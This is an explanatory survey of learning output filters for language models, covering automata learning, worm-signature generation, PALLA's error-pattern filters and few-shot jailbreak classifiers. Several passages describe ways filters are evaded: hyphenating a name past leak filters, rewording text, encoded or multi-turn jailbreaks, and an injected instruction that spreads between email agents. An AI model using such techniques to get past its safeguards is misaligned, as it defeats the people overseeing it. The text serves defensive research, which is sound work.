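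The method is still far from working on a full chatbot. With two kinds of brackets, its automaton for the larger model had more than 1,000 states and still did not fit all the examples. The method also needs more computation as the vocabulary grows. The automaton would be a poor output filter, since it accepts whatever the model can write, including forbidden strings. It is more useful for an audit, where a developer compares it with the policy to find violations before users do.

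### A language model as the labeller

A learner that asks hundreds of questions can exhaust a human reviewer. In *L*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, answer the questions instead. It replied yes, no or unsure, using a plain-English description of the task. They tested this on a robot in a grid world that had to avoid lava, reach a charging tile and, if it touched water, dry off before charging. The learner also had two demonstrations of the task, from which another algorithm guessed further labels.

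The learner often found the correct automaton or a close equivalent when it used the model's answers, but without them it never found one that scored as well as the correct one. Asking the model more questions generally helped, as did letting it answer "unsure". Without that option, the model often reasoned that it was unsure and then made up an answer, which added rules to the automaton that neither the description nor the examples supported.

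The choice of questions also mattered. A learner that asked about strings on which two small candidate automata disagreed did at least as well as L*. L* asked many unimportant questions, which gave the model more chances to answer wrongly.

When Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues asked the model to write a whole automaton, the results looked almost random. Systems from 2026 do write regular expressions directly. *ReSyn* (2026) introduces a model with 10 million parameters that matches one with 300 million at finding an expression from examples, but warns that earlier systems may have learned to handle only simplified expressions. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), language-model agents propose expressions and revise them after seeing counterexamples. A benchmark can supply counterexamples because it contains the correct expression, but a developer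 must rely on reported errors. An expression that fits a few examples may be wrong everywhere else, but the developer can check it on about 30 fresh labelled examples, like any filter written in advance.

The person who labels those examples should not rely on the model that helped to build the filter. L* reproduces its labeller's errors and can spread a single error to infinitely many strings. In the example with two digits, suppose the labeller wrongly calls "7x7" unsafe. The beginning "7x" then has the same entries in the table as "7", so the learner puts both in state 2, and the filter blocks every output that contains two digits anywhere. Independently labelled examples would soon reveal this, but if the same model labels the test examples and makes the same mistake, the filter will pass the test. A stronger model would make fewer such mistakes, but even a model that read the description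 perfectly would leave a gap in the filter if the person who wrote the description forgot a rule.

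## Worm signatures learned from captured traffic

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines over a network. In the early 2000s, network administrators filtered worms by searching incoming traffic for signatures, which are byte patterns known from earlier attacks. Experts wrote these by hand, typically hours or days after a new worm appeared, and by then it could have infected most vulnerable machines. Between 2004 and 2008, several research groups tried to learn signatures automatically from a few captured samples and a pool of harmless traffic. This resembles learning an output filter from a few unsafe examples and many safe ones. A worm request that gets through is a miss, and a harmless request that matches the signature is an over-block.

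The first systems looked for one long string that all the samples shared, much like the search for "Blue Heron". This fails if the worm changes its appearance with every copy, for example by encrypting most of itself under a new key each time. But *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) showed that a worm usually can't change all of its bytes. It gets in through a flaw in a particular server program, so it has to send the bytes that lead the program to that flaw and take control there. The researchers examined more than fifteen flaws and found that nearly all required some fixed bytes. These come in short, scattered pieces, some of them common in harmless traffic, so a good signature has to combine several.

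### How Polygraph builds a signature

Polygraph first extracts tokens, which are strings of at least two bytes that occur in at least three samples. It drops any token that occurs only inside a longer one, such as "TTP" when it is always part of "HTTP". It then builds a signature in one of three forms.

A conjunction signature blocks any request that contains every token common to all the samples, in any order. This is the cautious strategy when only unsafe examples are available.

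A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order, which makes it a banned subsequence with whole tokens as its symbols. To find the order, Polygraph aligns the samples, adding a point for each matching byte and subtracting 0.8 for each gap. For example, the strings "oxnxexzxtwox" and "ytwoyoynyeyz" share the letters o, n, e and z in order, and also the unbroken string "two". Without the penalty, Polygraph would choose the four letters, because they match more bytes. With it, they score 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6, so Polygraph chooses "two", which scores 3. This is the better choice because a random string of 1,000 bytes has a 54.8 per cent chance of containing the four letters in order, but only about a 0.006 per cent chance of containing "two".

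A Bayes signature gives each token a score that depends on how much more common the token is in worm samples than in harmless traffic. It blocks a request if its tokens' scores add up to more than a threshold. Polygraph sets the threshold so the signature blocks no more than a chosen share of the harmless pool.

To test these signatures, Newsome and colleagues took three real exploits, two against web servers and one against DNS servers, which look up internet addresses. They simulated a perfect disguise by filling every byte that wasn't essential to the exploit with random values. The table shows the over-blocks for one web worm, measured on 125,301 requests, and for the DNS worm, on a million requests.

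| Signature | Over-blocks, web worm | Over-blocks, DNS worm |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% | 0.33% |
| Best single string, chosen with hindsight | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% | 0 |
| Token subsequence | 0.0008% | 0 |
| Bayes | 0.008% | 0.0023% |

None of these signatures missed a worm. The longest shared string matched so much harmless web traffic because it was part of the standard first line of a request. For the same worm, the conjunction blocked three harmless requests and the token subsequence blocked one. The Bayes signature was no better than a single string because one token scored 3.15, enough to pass the threshold of 1.99 alone, while all the others together scored only about 0.12.

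Three samples were enough for a correct signature of any form. With two samples, the signatures missed every later copy of the worm. A rough calculation for the web worm shows why. Each copy had about 900 bytes that could take any value, so two copies would share about 12 two-byte strings by chance. A signature that requires even one of these strings would miss about 99 per cent of later copies. Three copies would share only about 0.2 such strings on average. So few samples were enough because the disguise was random. If the free bytes vary less, samples have more in common by accident, and the conjunction and token-subsequence signatures need more samples.

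### Harmless samples among the worms

The samples come from an automatic detector that sometimes flags harmless requests. One harmless request among the samples can remove the right tokens from a conjunction signature, as in the search for "Blue Heron". Mixing samples of two different worms can have the same effect.

Polygraph deals with both by clustering. It starts with each sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose joint signature would over-block least on the harmless pool. It stops when any merger would over-block too much, and it ignores clusters of fewer than three samples. In tests with five worm samples and up to 50 harmless ones, the conjunction and token-subsequence signatures still caught every worm. When most of the samples were harmless, some harmless samples also formed clusters, and for the web worm their signatures added up to about 1 per cent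 of over-blocks. Bayes signatures needed no clustering, but they missed every worm once more than 80 per cent of the samples were harmless, because Polygraph only scored tokens found in at least a fifth of the samples.

Clustering is not guaranteed to work, however. *Hamsa* (Li, Sanghi and colleagues, 2006) describes a set of samples, only 1 per cent of them harmless, in which each version of the worm resembles one of the harmless requests more than the other versions. Polygraph then groups the samples wrongly and never finds the tokens that all the versions share.

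Li and colleagues prove that finding the best set of tokens is NP-hard when some samples are harmless, so their system, Hamsa, uses a greedy method. At each step, it considers only tokens that bring over-blocks on the harmless pool below a limit for that step, and adds the one that keeps the most samples matching the signature. The limits get stricter as the signature grows. Hamsa counts how often each token occurs but ignores the order of tokens, which a worm's author can obscure.

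The method has a provable limit on misses if the worm's fixed tokens are rare enough in harmless traffic. Suppose there are five fixed tokens, at most 20 per cent of harmless requests contain the rarest, at most 8 per cent also contain a second, and at most 4, 2 and 1 per cent contain the first three, four and five. If Hamsa uses these percentages as its limits and a share α of the samples are really worms, the signature misses at most

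0.35 × (1 − α)/α

of the worm samples, where 0.35 is the sum of the five limits.

The proof compares each token Hamsa picks with the next fixed token. Every worm sample contains all the fixed tokens, so adding the next one would lose none of the worm samples that the signature still matches. Hamsa picks the token that keeps the most samples, so it can lose worm samples only if at least as many harmless samples match in their place. The limit for that step caps the number of harmless samples that can match. With 80 worm samples and 20 harmless ones, the five steps together can lose at most 0.35 × 20 = 7 worm samples, or 8.75 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the samples are harmless, the steps can lose at most 1.84 per cent of the worm samples.

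The theorem holds whatever other bytes the worm's author chooses, provided that the harmless samples resemble the harmless pool. It covers only the samples that Hamsa has received. To extend it to later copies of the worm, Li and colleagues assume that the worm's author can't control which copies Hamsa captures.

Hamsa caught all 5,000 further samples of each of five worms. For three of them, it blocked nothing in a large collection of harmless traffic. For the other two, which the researchers had disguised with publicly available tools, it blocked 0.06 and 0.18 per cent of that traffic. It was also 64 to 361 times faster than Polygraph. Ten samples were enough for the first three worms even when two of the ten were harmless, but the disguised worms needed more. In one disguised worm, 95 per cent of copies happened to contain the letters "ER". The chance that every worm sample contains them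 is 66 per cent with eight worm samples, 13 per cent with 40 and less than 2 per cent with 80. A signature that includes "ER" misses the other 5 per cent of copies, so Li and colleagues recommend about 100 samples for an unknown worm.

### Mistakes an adversary can force

Hamsa could not be tested on polymorphic worms from the internet because none were known, and worm authors had no widely used learned signatures to evade. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) compared this with the early days of spam, when senders wrote plain sales pitches because there were no automatic filters to evade. Once a worm's author has a reason to adapt, even correctly labelled samples can mislead a learner, because the author decides what else the samples have in common.

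In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008), Venkataraman, Blum and Song proved that this problem affects every learner of such signatures. In their model, the learner classifies strings one at a time and can revise its signature after receiving each correct label. The true signature is a conjunction of n tokens. For each real token, the adversary can supply decoys that look equally plausible to the learner. A real token and its decoys form a "reflecting set" of r tokens, so there are rⁿ possible signatures.

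Suppose there are five real tokens, each in a reflecting set of eight. The adversary presents a string containing every token from four of the sets and half the tokens from the fifth, so the string is unsafe if and only if the fifth set's real token is in that half. An adversary who can predict the learner's answer can make it wrong, and the correct label only narrows the choice from eight tokens to four. Two more mistakes narrow it to one. Repeating this for each set forces 15 mistakes, or n log₂ r for n real tokens in sets of size r. If the learner guesses at random, the adversary can still force half as many mistakes on average.

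These limits hold even if the learner uses another kind of filter, such as a neural network, and even if every label is correct. An adversary also can't force many more mistakes than this. A learner that takes a majority vote among all the remaining signatures makes at most 15 mistakes here, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those signatures. An efficient algorithm called Winnow, which adjusts a weight for each token after a mistake, makes roughly n(log r + log n) mistakes.

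The learner does much worse if it may make only one type of error.

| Requirement | Mistakes an adversary can force | With n = 5 and r = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | n log₂ r | 15 |
| Never over-block | n(r − 1) misses | 35 |
| Never miss | rⁿ − 1 over-blocks | 32,767 |

A learner that must never block a harmless string can block a string only if every remaining signature matches it. The adversary can send a worm that lacks a single decoy, and the learner has to let it through because the missing token might be a real one. Each such miss eliminates one of the 35 decoys. If the learner must instead never miss a worm, it has to block any string that matches at least one remaining signature. The adversary can then send harmless strings that each contain one token from every set, and each wrongly blocked string eliminates only one of the 32,768 combinations. Venkataraman and colleagues compare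 these cases to learning from unsafe examples alone and from safe examples alone. An unsafe example reveals much more because it must contain all the real tokens, while a safe one may lack any of them.

The limits are weaker if harmless traffic never contains most of the real tokens together. Suppose the signature has ten tokens, and at most five of them appear together in harmless traffic. A learner can then classify traffic correctly without identifying every real token, because any request with more than five of them must be a worm. Venkataraman and colleagues call the largest share of the tokens that appears together in harmless traffic the overlap ratio d, here 0.5. For learners that add up token weights and compare the total with a threshold, the number of mistakes an adversary can provably force falls from n log₂ r to log r / log(1/d). With reflecting sets of eight, it falls from 30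 to three. A particular learner may still make more mistakes than this.

### Fixed bytes and free wording

These limits are all finite because the real tokens never change. If the adversary could replace them, the learner might never stop making mistakes. A worm's author can't replace them because the vulnerable server program responds only to certain bytes. But a person who reads a chatbot's answer can understand the same harmful content in many wordings. Even worms may now escape this constraint. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to devise a new attack for each machine.

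Suppose a harmful sentence has ten important words and a model chooses each at random from three synonyms, giving 59,049 possible versions. After five samples, the expected number of important words common to all five is 10/81, or about 0.12. More samples helped Polygraph separate the fixed tokens from the accidental ones, but here they leave it with no signature, or one made of words like "the" and "of". Clustering would help only by learning a separate signature for each group of similar wordings, which takes at least three samples per group.

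A language model may reword text without any adversary asking it to. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that stops a model from exactly copying sequences of words from its training data. The model often produced close paraphrases instead, with small changes to spelling, punctuation or word choice. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, in which a model's most likely continuation of one passage differed from the original by one character. That version had a probability of 14.8 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for the exact original. A ban on the exact passage would miss the more likely version. Polygraph's tokens would catch both, because the two versions share long stretches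 of text, but they would not catch a thorough paraphrase.

The closest recent parallel to a worm made of text is an experiment in Xiao's *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026). Xiao planted an instruction in an AI email agent's records to do a harmless sum and pass the instruction on. Of 72 versions with different wording or formatting, 19 led the agent to write a reply that made two further agents do new sums. A filter that measured how closely each reply resembled the agent's records missed eight of these 19 replies. It also blocked 70 of 192 legitimate replies, including every one that correctly quoted or reused a whole record as the user had asked. When the filter required a closer resemblance before blocking, it still blocked 15 legitimate replies but caught only one of the 19. The experiment doesn't directly test Polygraph's method, because this filter compares texts and doesn't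 learn tokens from samples. But it shows that an instruction can still affect later agents after its wording has changed too much for such a filter to recognise.

Polygraph's method still suits outputs that are harmful only if they contain certain exact strings, such as an access key or the address of a malicious website. A developer with a few leaked outputs and a large pool of safe ones could extract the shared tokens, use clustering to separate unrelated leaks, and measure how often the filter blocks safe outputs before using it. To check whether this can work, the developer can apply Hamsa's condition by counting how often the shared tokens occur together in safe outputs. A secret project's name should almost never appear there, but the tokens shared by false accusations may occur together quite often.

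## Filters learned from a language model's own mistakes

A chatbot's developer can collect its mistakes by running the model, whereas researchers who study computer worms have to capture one first. If a program can recognise those mistakes, as a compiler recognises code that doesn't compile, labelling them also takes almost no human effort. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) uses both advantages in PALLA, an algorithm that learns filters for one model doing one kind of task.

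PALLA relies on models repeating the same mistakes. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, writes programs in the compiler language MLIR, it often calls a "softmax" operation that doesn't exist under that name. A filter that bans three such names accounted for about a third of the times PALLA's filters stopped this model.

PALLA samples outputs from the model, has the checker label them, and groups the bad ones by the error the checker reports. A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the bad outputs in each group along with some good ones and writes short Python programs to tell them apart. PALLA keeps a program only if it catches bad outputs from its group and blocks no more than 1 per cent of good outputs. If a program fails, PALLA sends the reason back to GPT-5.4-mini for another attempt, up to a fixed number of times.

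PALLA goes through this process three times, because a filtered model makes different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 500 programs in TypeScript, 260 failed with the same syntax error. After the first round of filters, only 7 did, but the number that used an undefined name rose from 23 to 51, which was enough for PALLA to learn a filter for that mistake too. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) similarly argues that once blocking changes what an AI agent proposes next, error rates measured without the filter may no longer apply.

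Many of the filters are regular expressions generated by a language model rather than by a procedure like L*. One of them is 86 characters long. If all expressions up to that length were equally plausible, the bound for finite classes would require about 3,950 labelled examples for a 10 per cent error rate, but PALLA never uses more than 500 in a round. It needs fewer because GPT-5.4-mini can use its prior knowledge of programming languages and English to propose sensible filters. The bound doesn't account for this knowledge, so the evidence for each filter has to come from testing it.

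### A filter that suits only one model

A prefix filter reads an unfinished output and can stop it early. Kim and colleagues call a prefix filter sound if it stops an output only when no continuation could make it valid. Amer and colleagues use "sound" for a filter with no misses, but here it means a filter with no over-blocks. No algorithm can check this property for every filter and checker, so PALLA aims for a weaker one. A filter is distributionally sound within ε if

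P(the output is valid and the filter would stop it) < ε,

where the output comes from one particular model, answering prompts from one particular source. The filter may forbid any number of valid outputs, provided that this model hardly ever writes them.

For example, PALLA learned a filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B that stops any TypeScript answer beginning with a space or a new line. Blank space at the start of a program is harmless, so the filter is not sound. But every sampled answer from this model that began that way failed, often because the model never wrote the function's body, so the filter stopped no valid programs. Google's Gemma 3 12B often starts a correct program with a new line, and the same filter would block most of what it writes.

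Read literally, the definition accepts any filter if the model almost never produces a valid output. PALLA's test is stricter because it applies the 1 per cent limit only to valid outputs and includes some that the model didn't generate, such as 390 solutions to the TypeScript problems. These additions help because the model's outputs may change once the filters are on.

If a filter written in advance stops none of about 300 valid outputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that it blocks at most 1 per cent of valid outputs. PALLA's test sets for TypeScript and summaries are at least that large, but the outputs aren't fresh, because GPT-5.4-mini can revise a filter after it fails on them. Errors can also add up across filters. A hundred filters that each stopped a different 1 per cent of valid programs would together stop all of them, and PALLA learned 132 for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TypeScript. In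 practice these did far less damage than that, and the model solved 29 of 50 test problems within ten attempts with them, compared with at most 16 without them.

### Stopping a model mid-sentence

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program run and halt it. Such a monitor can halt a program only for what has already happened, so every violation of an enforceable policy must have a beginning that no continuation can repair. A monitor can enforce "send no message after reading a file", but not "no user waits forever", because the wait might always end at the next step. Setting a maximum waiting time gives every violation such a beginning, but Schneider notes that halting a program can't enforce every policy that meets this condition.

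A filter can enforce a ban on certain strings or subsequences by stopping the output as soon as one appears, since later text can't remove it. But if a policy requires medical advice to include a suggestion to see a doctor, the filter has to wait for the whole output, because the suggestion may come in the last sentence.

A filter can't block an invalid name without also blocking any valid name that starts with it. Suppose a programming library has a function called list.printAll but none called list.print. A filter that stops the model at "list.print" also prevents it from writing "list.printAll". This problem arose in a further experiment with PALLA, on database queries. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, repeatedly wrote queries for a column called "results.status", which didn't exist, though "results.statusId" did. The filter for this mistake failed validation, and the filters that PALLA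 kept for Llama caught fewer than a tenth of its bad queries.

Kim and colleagues present this as a limit of prefix filters, but waiting for one more character would often solve it. After "list.print(", the name can no longer become "list.printAll", so the filter can safely stop there. The same applies to the temporary passwords of the form idX-kX. "id4-k4" is a password for user 4, but it may also be the beginning of the harmless string "id4-k47", so the filter has to wait until the word ends.

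An ordinary compiler can't serve as a prefix filter, because it rejects nearly every unfinished program. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built a prefix filter by hand for a large part of TypeScript. Their automaton tracks the type of each expression, such as number or text, and rejects the model's next token if it finds no way to complete the program correctly. The filter more than halved compilation errors and, unlike the whitespace filter, works for any model. But designing it required experts in programming languages, while PALLA needs only a compiler and samples.

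### Restarting without changing the rest

The simplest way to replace an output that a filter blocks is rejection sampling, which discards the output and generates new ones until one passes. If a fraction p of attempts pass, the model needs 1/p attempts on average.

Forbidding only the offending word and letting the model continue from there takes less computation than rejection sampling, but it distorts the output. Suppose half of a model's summaries begin "The employee, named" and half begin "The employee asked". The first beginning leads to a name 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent, so only one in ten of the summaries without a name starts with "The employee, named". If the filter merely forbids the name, half of all summaries will still start that way and then continue awkwardly. Rejection sampling keeps the share at one in ten, but needs two attempts per summary on average.

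PALLA uses a faster form of rejection sampling, which Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*. The sampler records rejected beginnings and subtracts their probability, so the model never repeats exactly the same mistake for the same prompt. Parys and colleagues prove that the accepted outputs keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model, and that rejections become rarer over time.

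In its full form, the sampler also checks the alternatives to each token along the way. In one example, a model that should write sums such as 1+0+1 writes "0++" instead. Ruling out only that beginning removes 9 per cent of the model's probability, compared with more than 60 per cent for ruling out every invalid alternative on the way there, such as starting with a plus sign. PALLA's version records only the beginning that a filter caught, so it loses some of the full sampler's speed.

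### Why training cannot replace the filter

A developer could avoid restarts by training the model not to write banned text. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, explain why this can't guarantee that the model never writes it. Suppose the policy bans the word "bad". The developer samples many outputs, deletes those that contain the word, and continues training the model on the rest, which is called fine-tuning.

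At each step, a language model gives every token a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^z / (sum of e^z over all tokens).

A word's probability is above zero for any finite score, and fine-tuning only replaces finite scores with other finite scores, so any output that was possible before fine-tuning is still possible afterwards. Fine-tuning is also slow to make the word "bad" rare, because the training data contains only safe examples and never shows the model that "bad" is wrong.

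A small remaining probability matters when a model has many users. If one output in a million contains the banned word, a service that produces a billion outputs a day will show it to users about 1,000 times a day. A filter that blocks any output containing the word reduces this to zero.

Even a model that could assign zero probabilities might be unable to imitate a filtered one. Kim, Thonet and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, some efficient model and efficient filter have a combined output that no efficient token-by-token model can reproduce. In the proof, the original model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the filter passes the output only if the solution is right. A model that reproduced the filtered outputs would start writing a puzzle only if the puzzle had a solution, so one could tell from its probabilities which puzzles are solvable, which is an NP-complete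 problem.

Training can still reduce the number of restarts. In one experiment, the filter accepted only texts that contained the word "amazing", and the original model needed about 435 attempts for each accepted text. After training, the model needed about 2.4 attempts (41.6 per cent passed). The filter still checked every output, so the guarantee was unaffected, and the accepted texts remained close to what the original model would have written.

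### What the filters caught

Kim and colleagues tested PALLA on four tasks with five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. The table's results are averages over the models, and the number of learning outputs is per round.

| Task | Checker | Outputs to learn from | Bad outputs caught by a model's own filters | Caught by another model's filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR programs | Compiler | 50 | 69.4% | 24.4% |
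| Molecules | Chemistry software and a score for drug-likeness | 100 | 56.7% | 13.9% |
| Summaries without private details | Search for the details | 500 | 83.4% | 68.1% |
| TypeScript programs | Compiler | 500 | 68.6% | 65.3% |

Filters for MLIR and molecules transferred poorly between models, even within the same family. Qwen2.5-14B's MLIR filters caught 84.8 per cent of its own bad programs but only 11.8 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's. The high figure for TypeScript is partly misleading because it counts only bad outputs. The whitespace filter catches all of Gemma's bad programs but would also block most of the good ones.

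The filters generally helped most where the models had made many mistakes. The share of Qwen2.5-14B's MLIR programs that compiled rose from 27.5 to 71.0 per cent. A grammar for MLIR did much worse, since it can't rule out operations that don't exist.

### Summaries that must not name anyone

The summarisation task is the closest of these tasks to an ordinary safety policy. Each model read a conversation between a worker and a human resources department and had to summarise it without revealing the worker's name, phone number, ID, email address or other contact details. The conversations came from a public dataset that labels all these details, so the checker could search each summary for them. PALLA learned from five summaries of each of 100 conversations, and the researchers tested the filters on ten summaries of each of 50 others.

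The filters had to work without being given the names in the new conversations, which was possible because the models revealed names in a few standard ways. One typical filter matches "named", "called", "identified as" or "referred to as", followed by a capitalised word. Others match phrases such as "approved by John".

| Model | Leaking summaries caught by its own filters | 95% interval | Caught by its three most active filters | Caught by other models' filters, on average |
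|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95.3% | 90.6–99.1% | 75.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 87.8–96.7% | 48.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.7% | 71.2–92.3% | 42.3% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.8% | 83.1–96.9% | 32.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.6% | 22.2–88.9% | 33.3% | 47.2% |

These filters transferred well because names were by far the most common leak for every model. The figure for Gemma is very uncertain because Gemma leaked something in only nine of its 500 summaries (1.8 per cent), and its filters caught five of the nine.

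With the filters on, the share of safe summaries rose significantly for every model except Gemma. The summaries also contained about as many permitted details as before, such as the dates of a holiday request. Individual filters can still block safe text. The filter that looks for "called" would block "the employee called Thursday to ask about leave", because it doesn't distinguish weekdays from names. It passed validation because safe summaries rarely contain such sentences.

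Restarts increased the number of tokens per summary by 26.5 per cent on average. For Qwen2.5-7B the increase was 73.8 per cent, mostly because the model kept naming people in its summaries of a few conversations. The worst conversation took 2,139 tokens per summary, while the model's unfiltered summaries averaged 143.

The number of extra tokens generated depends on where mistakes occur in an output as well as how often. Llama tended to add an explanation in plain English after its TypeScript programs, which stopped them from compiling. Each restart therefore meant generating a whole program again, and the number of tokens per program rose fivefold. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which made far more mistakes, it rose tenfold.

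### Too few mistakes to learn from

The filters PALLA learned for Gemma's TypeScript programs caught only 4 per cent of the bad ones. Since 95 per cent of Gemma's programs compiled, PALLA had only 25 bad programs among 500 to learn from.

This is a serious problem for filters against rare harms, because the safer a model already is, the more outputs a developer has to generate and label to find its remaining mistakes. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, finding 25 would take about 250,000 labelled outputs, and 25 weren't enough for PALLA here.

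Models that seem safe can still produce harmful outputs on rare occasions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to obtain someone's bank details. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6 to 63.9 per cent. A filter trained on the single answers to each request would have had about five harmful examples from either model.

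One of at least three ways to get more examples is to deliberately make the model give harmful answers more often. Angell and colleagues do this by shifting the model's internal activations, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This lets them estimate the probability of harm with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They use the answers to measure risk, but a developer could also use them as unsafe examples, and use the weights to identify which ones the original model is likely to produce.

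A developer can also borrow filters from a model that makes more mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B's filters caught 55.6 per cent of Gemma's leaking summaries, the same share as Gemma's own filters. For TypeScript, Qwen2.5-1.5B's filters caught 56.0 per cent of Gemma's bad programs even without the whitespace filter, compared with 4 per cent for Gemma's own. The developer would have to test borrowed filters on the safer model's good outputs, which are plentiful. This test would have ruled out the whitespace filter immediately.

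The third is to provoke failures. *AgentGuard* (2026) starts from 642 recorded failures of AI agents that write code. In each, someone had added a step to an otherwise ordinary task to make the agent misbehave. The system condensed 461 of these failures into 15 rules for agents to follow. *AutoSpec* (2026) uses failures, including provoked ones, to correct an existing set of safety rules. But provoked failures may differ from accidental ones, so a filter that catches most of one kind may miss most of the other.

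### A reliable checker and no adversary

Learned filters can be very accurate when a perfect checker is available to train them. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a Google model wrote code to reject its own illegal moves in 145 text-based games, including chess. The game reported every illegal move, and the model revised the code until there were none. In new test games, every move was legal. The score measured only whether moves were legal, so it didn't penalise code that also rejected some legal moves. But the model beat a larger one in 9 of 16 two-player games, so any such rejections can't have done much harm.

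PALLA's checker for summaries was less complete. It searched for private details exactly as they appear in the dataset, so it would accept "J. Smith" in place of "John Smith", or a description that fits only one employee. PALLA can't learn to catch leaks that its checker labels safe, and these leaks aren't included in the measured catch rates. Kim, Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee has the same limit. It ensures only that every output passes the filter, however poor the filter is.

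For many harms, such as dangerous medical advice, no automatic checker can label answers as reliably as a compiler labels code. The harm may also not become irreversible at any definite point. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) therefore trains a filter to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished answer are. Like PALLA's whitespace filter, it stops an output because of how the text usually continues, so it will sometimes stop an answer that would have been harmless.

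Kim and colleagues did not test their filters against users trying to get past them. The catch rates and the 1 per cent limit on over-blocks both assume that new prompts resemble those used for learning. A user could defeat both the name filters and the checker by asking for the employee's name with hyphens between the letters. Worm authors could choose what their samples had in common, and a user who chooses the prompts has similar influence over a model's outputs. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording of a request, with no bad intent, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

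## Classifiers built from a few examples of a new harm

Harmful content can keep its meaning while nearly all its words change. Suppose people start using a chatbot to write messages in which the sender pretends to be a relative who urgently needs money. One message mentions a lost phone, another a hospital bill and a third a missed flight, so the messages have almost no distinctive phrases in common. But a person who has read five of them would recognise a sixth, and a language model trained on much of the internet may be able to as well.

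A developer can use the five messages in at least three ways. The first is to fine-tune an existing classifier on the messages and some harmless text. The second is to compare embeddings, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so the filter stores the embeddings of the five messages and blocks any output whose embedding is close to theirs. The third is to put the messages in a language model's prompt, along with a written policy, and ask the model whether a new output breaks the policy.

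### String rules against learned classifiers

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, compared versions of all three against regular expressions. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers that a model would normally refuse to give. Their filters check the user's prompt rather than the model's output, mainly because this causes less delay. Recognising reworded text is much the same problem for prompts and outputs.

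The experiment covered six types of attack, such as writing a request in code or leading up to it over several turns of conversation. The defender saw a few successful attacks of each type. The researchers then tested the filter on new attacks of the same type and on a variant of that type, such as one that used a different code. The test attacks asked for different harmful things from those the defender had seen.

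One attack is very little to train on, so Llama 3.1 70B wrote variants of it. The model summarised the strategy of the observed attack and applied it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per type. Some attempts failed. One variant meant to ask for a weapon asked for an emergency warning device instead, so it went into the training data with the wrong label.

| Method | How it uses the attacks and variants |
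|---|---|
| Regular expressions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet tries up to five times to write an expression that matches each one but no known harmless prompt |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the classifier Llama Guard 2 on 5,000 to 6,000 of them and as many harmless prompts |
| Embeddings | Fits a weighted sum of each embedding's numbers that separates them from harmless prompts |
| Examples in the prompt | Shows Llama Guard 2 the five that most resemble the new prompt |
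| Added reminder | Adds a sentence to the user's prompt that reminds the model of its principles |

After one observed attack of each type, fine-tuning cut the share of successful attacks more than 240-fold on the known types and more than 15-fold on the changed versions. The regular expressions cut it more than 15-fold on the known types but, like other string rules, lost far more of their effect when the attacks changed. The embedding method weakened similarly.

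Most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from the variants. When the researchers trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded, averaged over known types and changed versions. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each type, about 1.3 per cent succeeded. The variants only halved the success rate of attacks against defences that used regular expressions and embeddings.

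All five methods blocked more harmless prompts than the original system did. The increase was smallest for fine-tuning, partly because the researchers set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged on the training data. The harmless prompts were ordinary chats, already filtered to remove inappropriate content. Few would have resembled an attack, so we can't tell much from this test about how often the filter would block a harmless puzzle written in code.

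Peng and colleagues also note that attackers who know about the method may find ways around it. The defender has to see an attack before responding to it, so the method is best suited to harms where a single failure does little damage.

### Five examples of a new rule

A year earlier, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) had reused old labelled examples as extra training data instead of generating new ones (*Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*). They assumed that a developer has many labelled examples for existing safety rules but only five for a new one. Their method finds the 100 old examples most similar to the five new ones and trains on all 105. It uses prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only about 50,000 numbers placed before every input.

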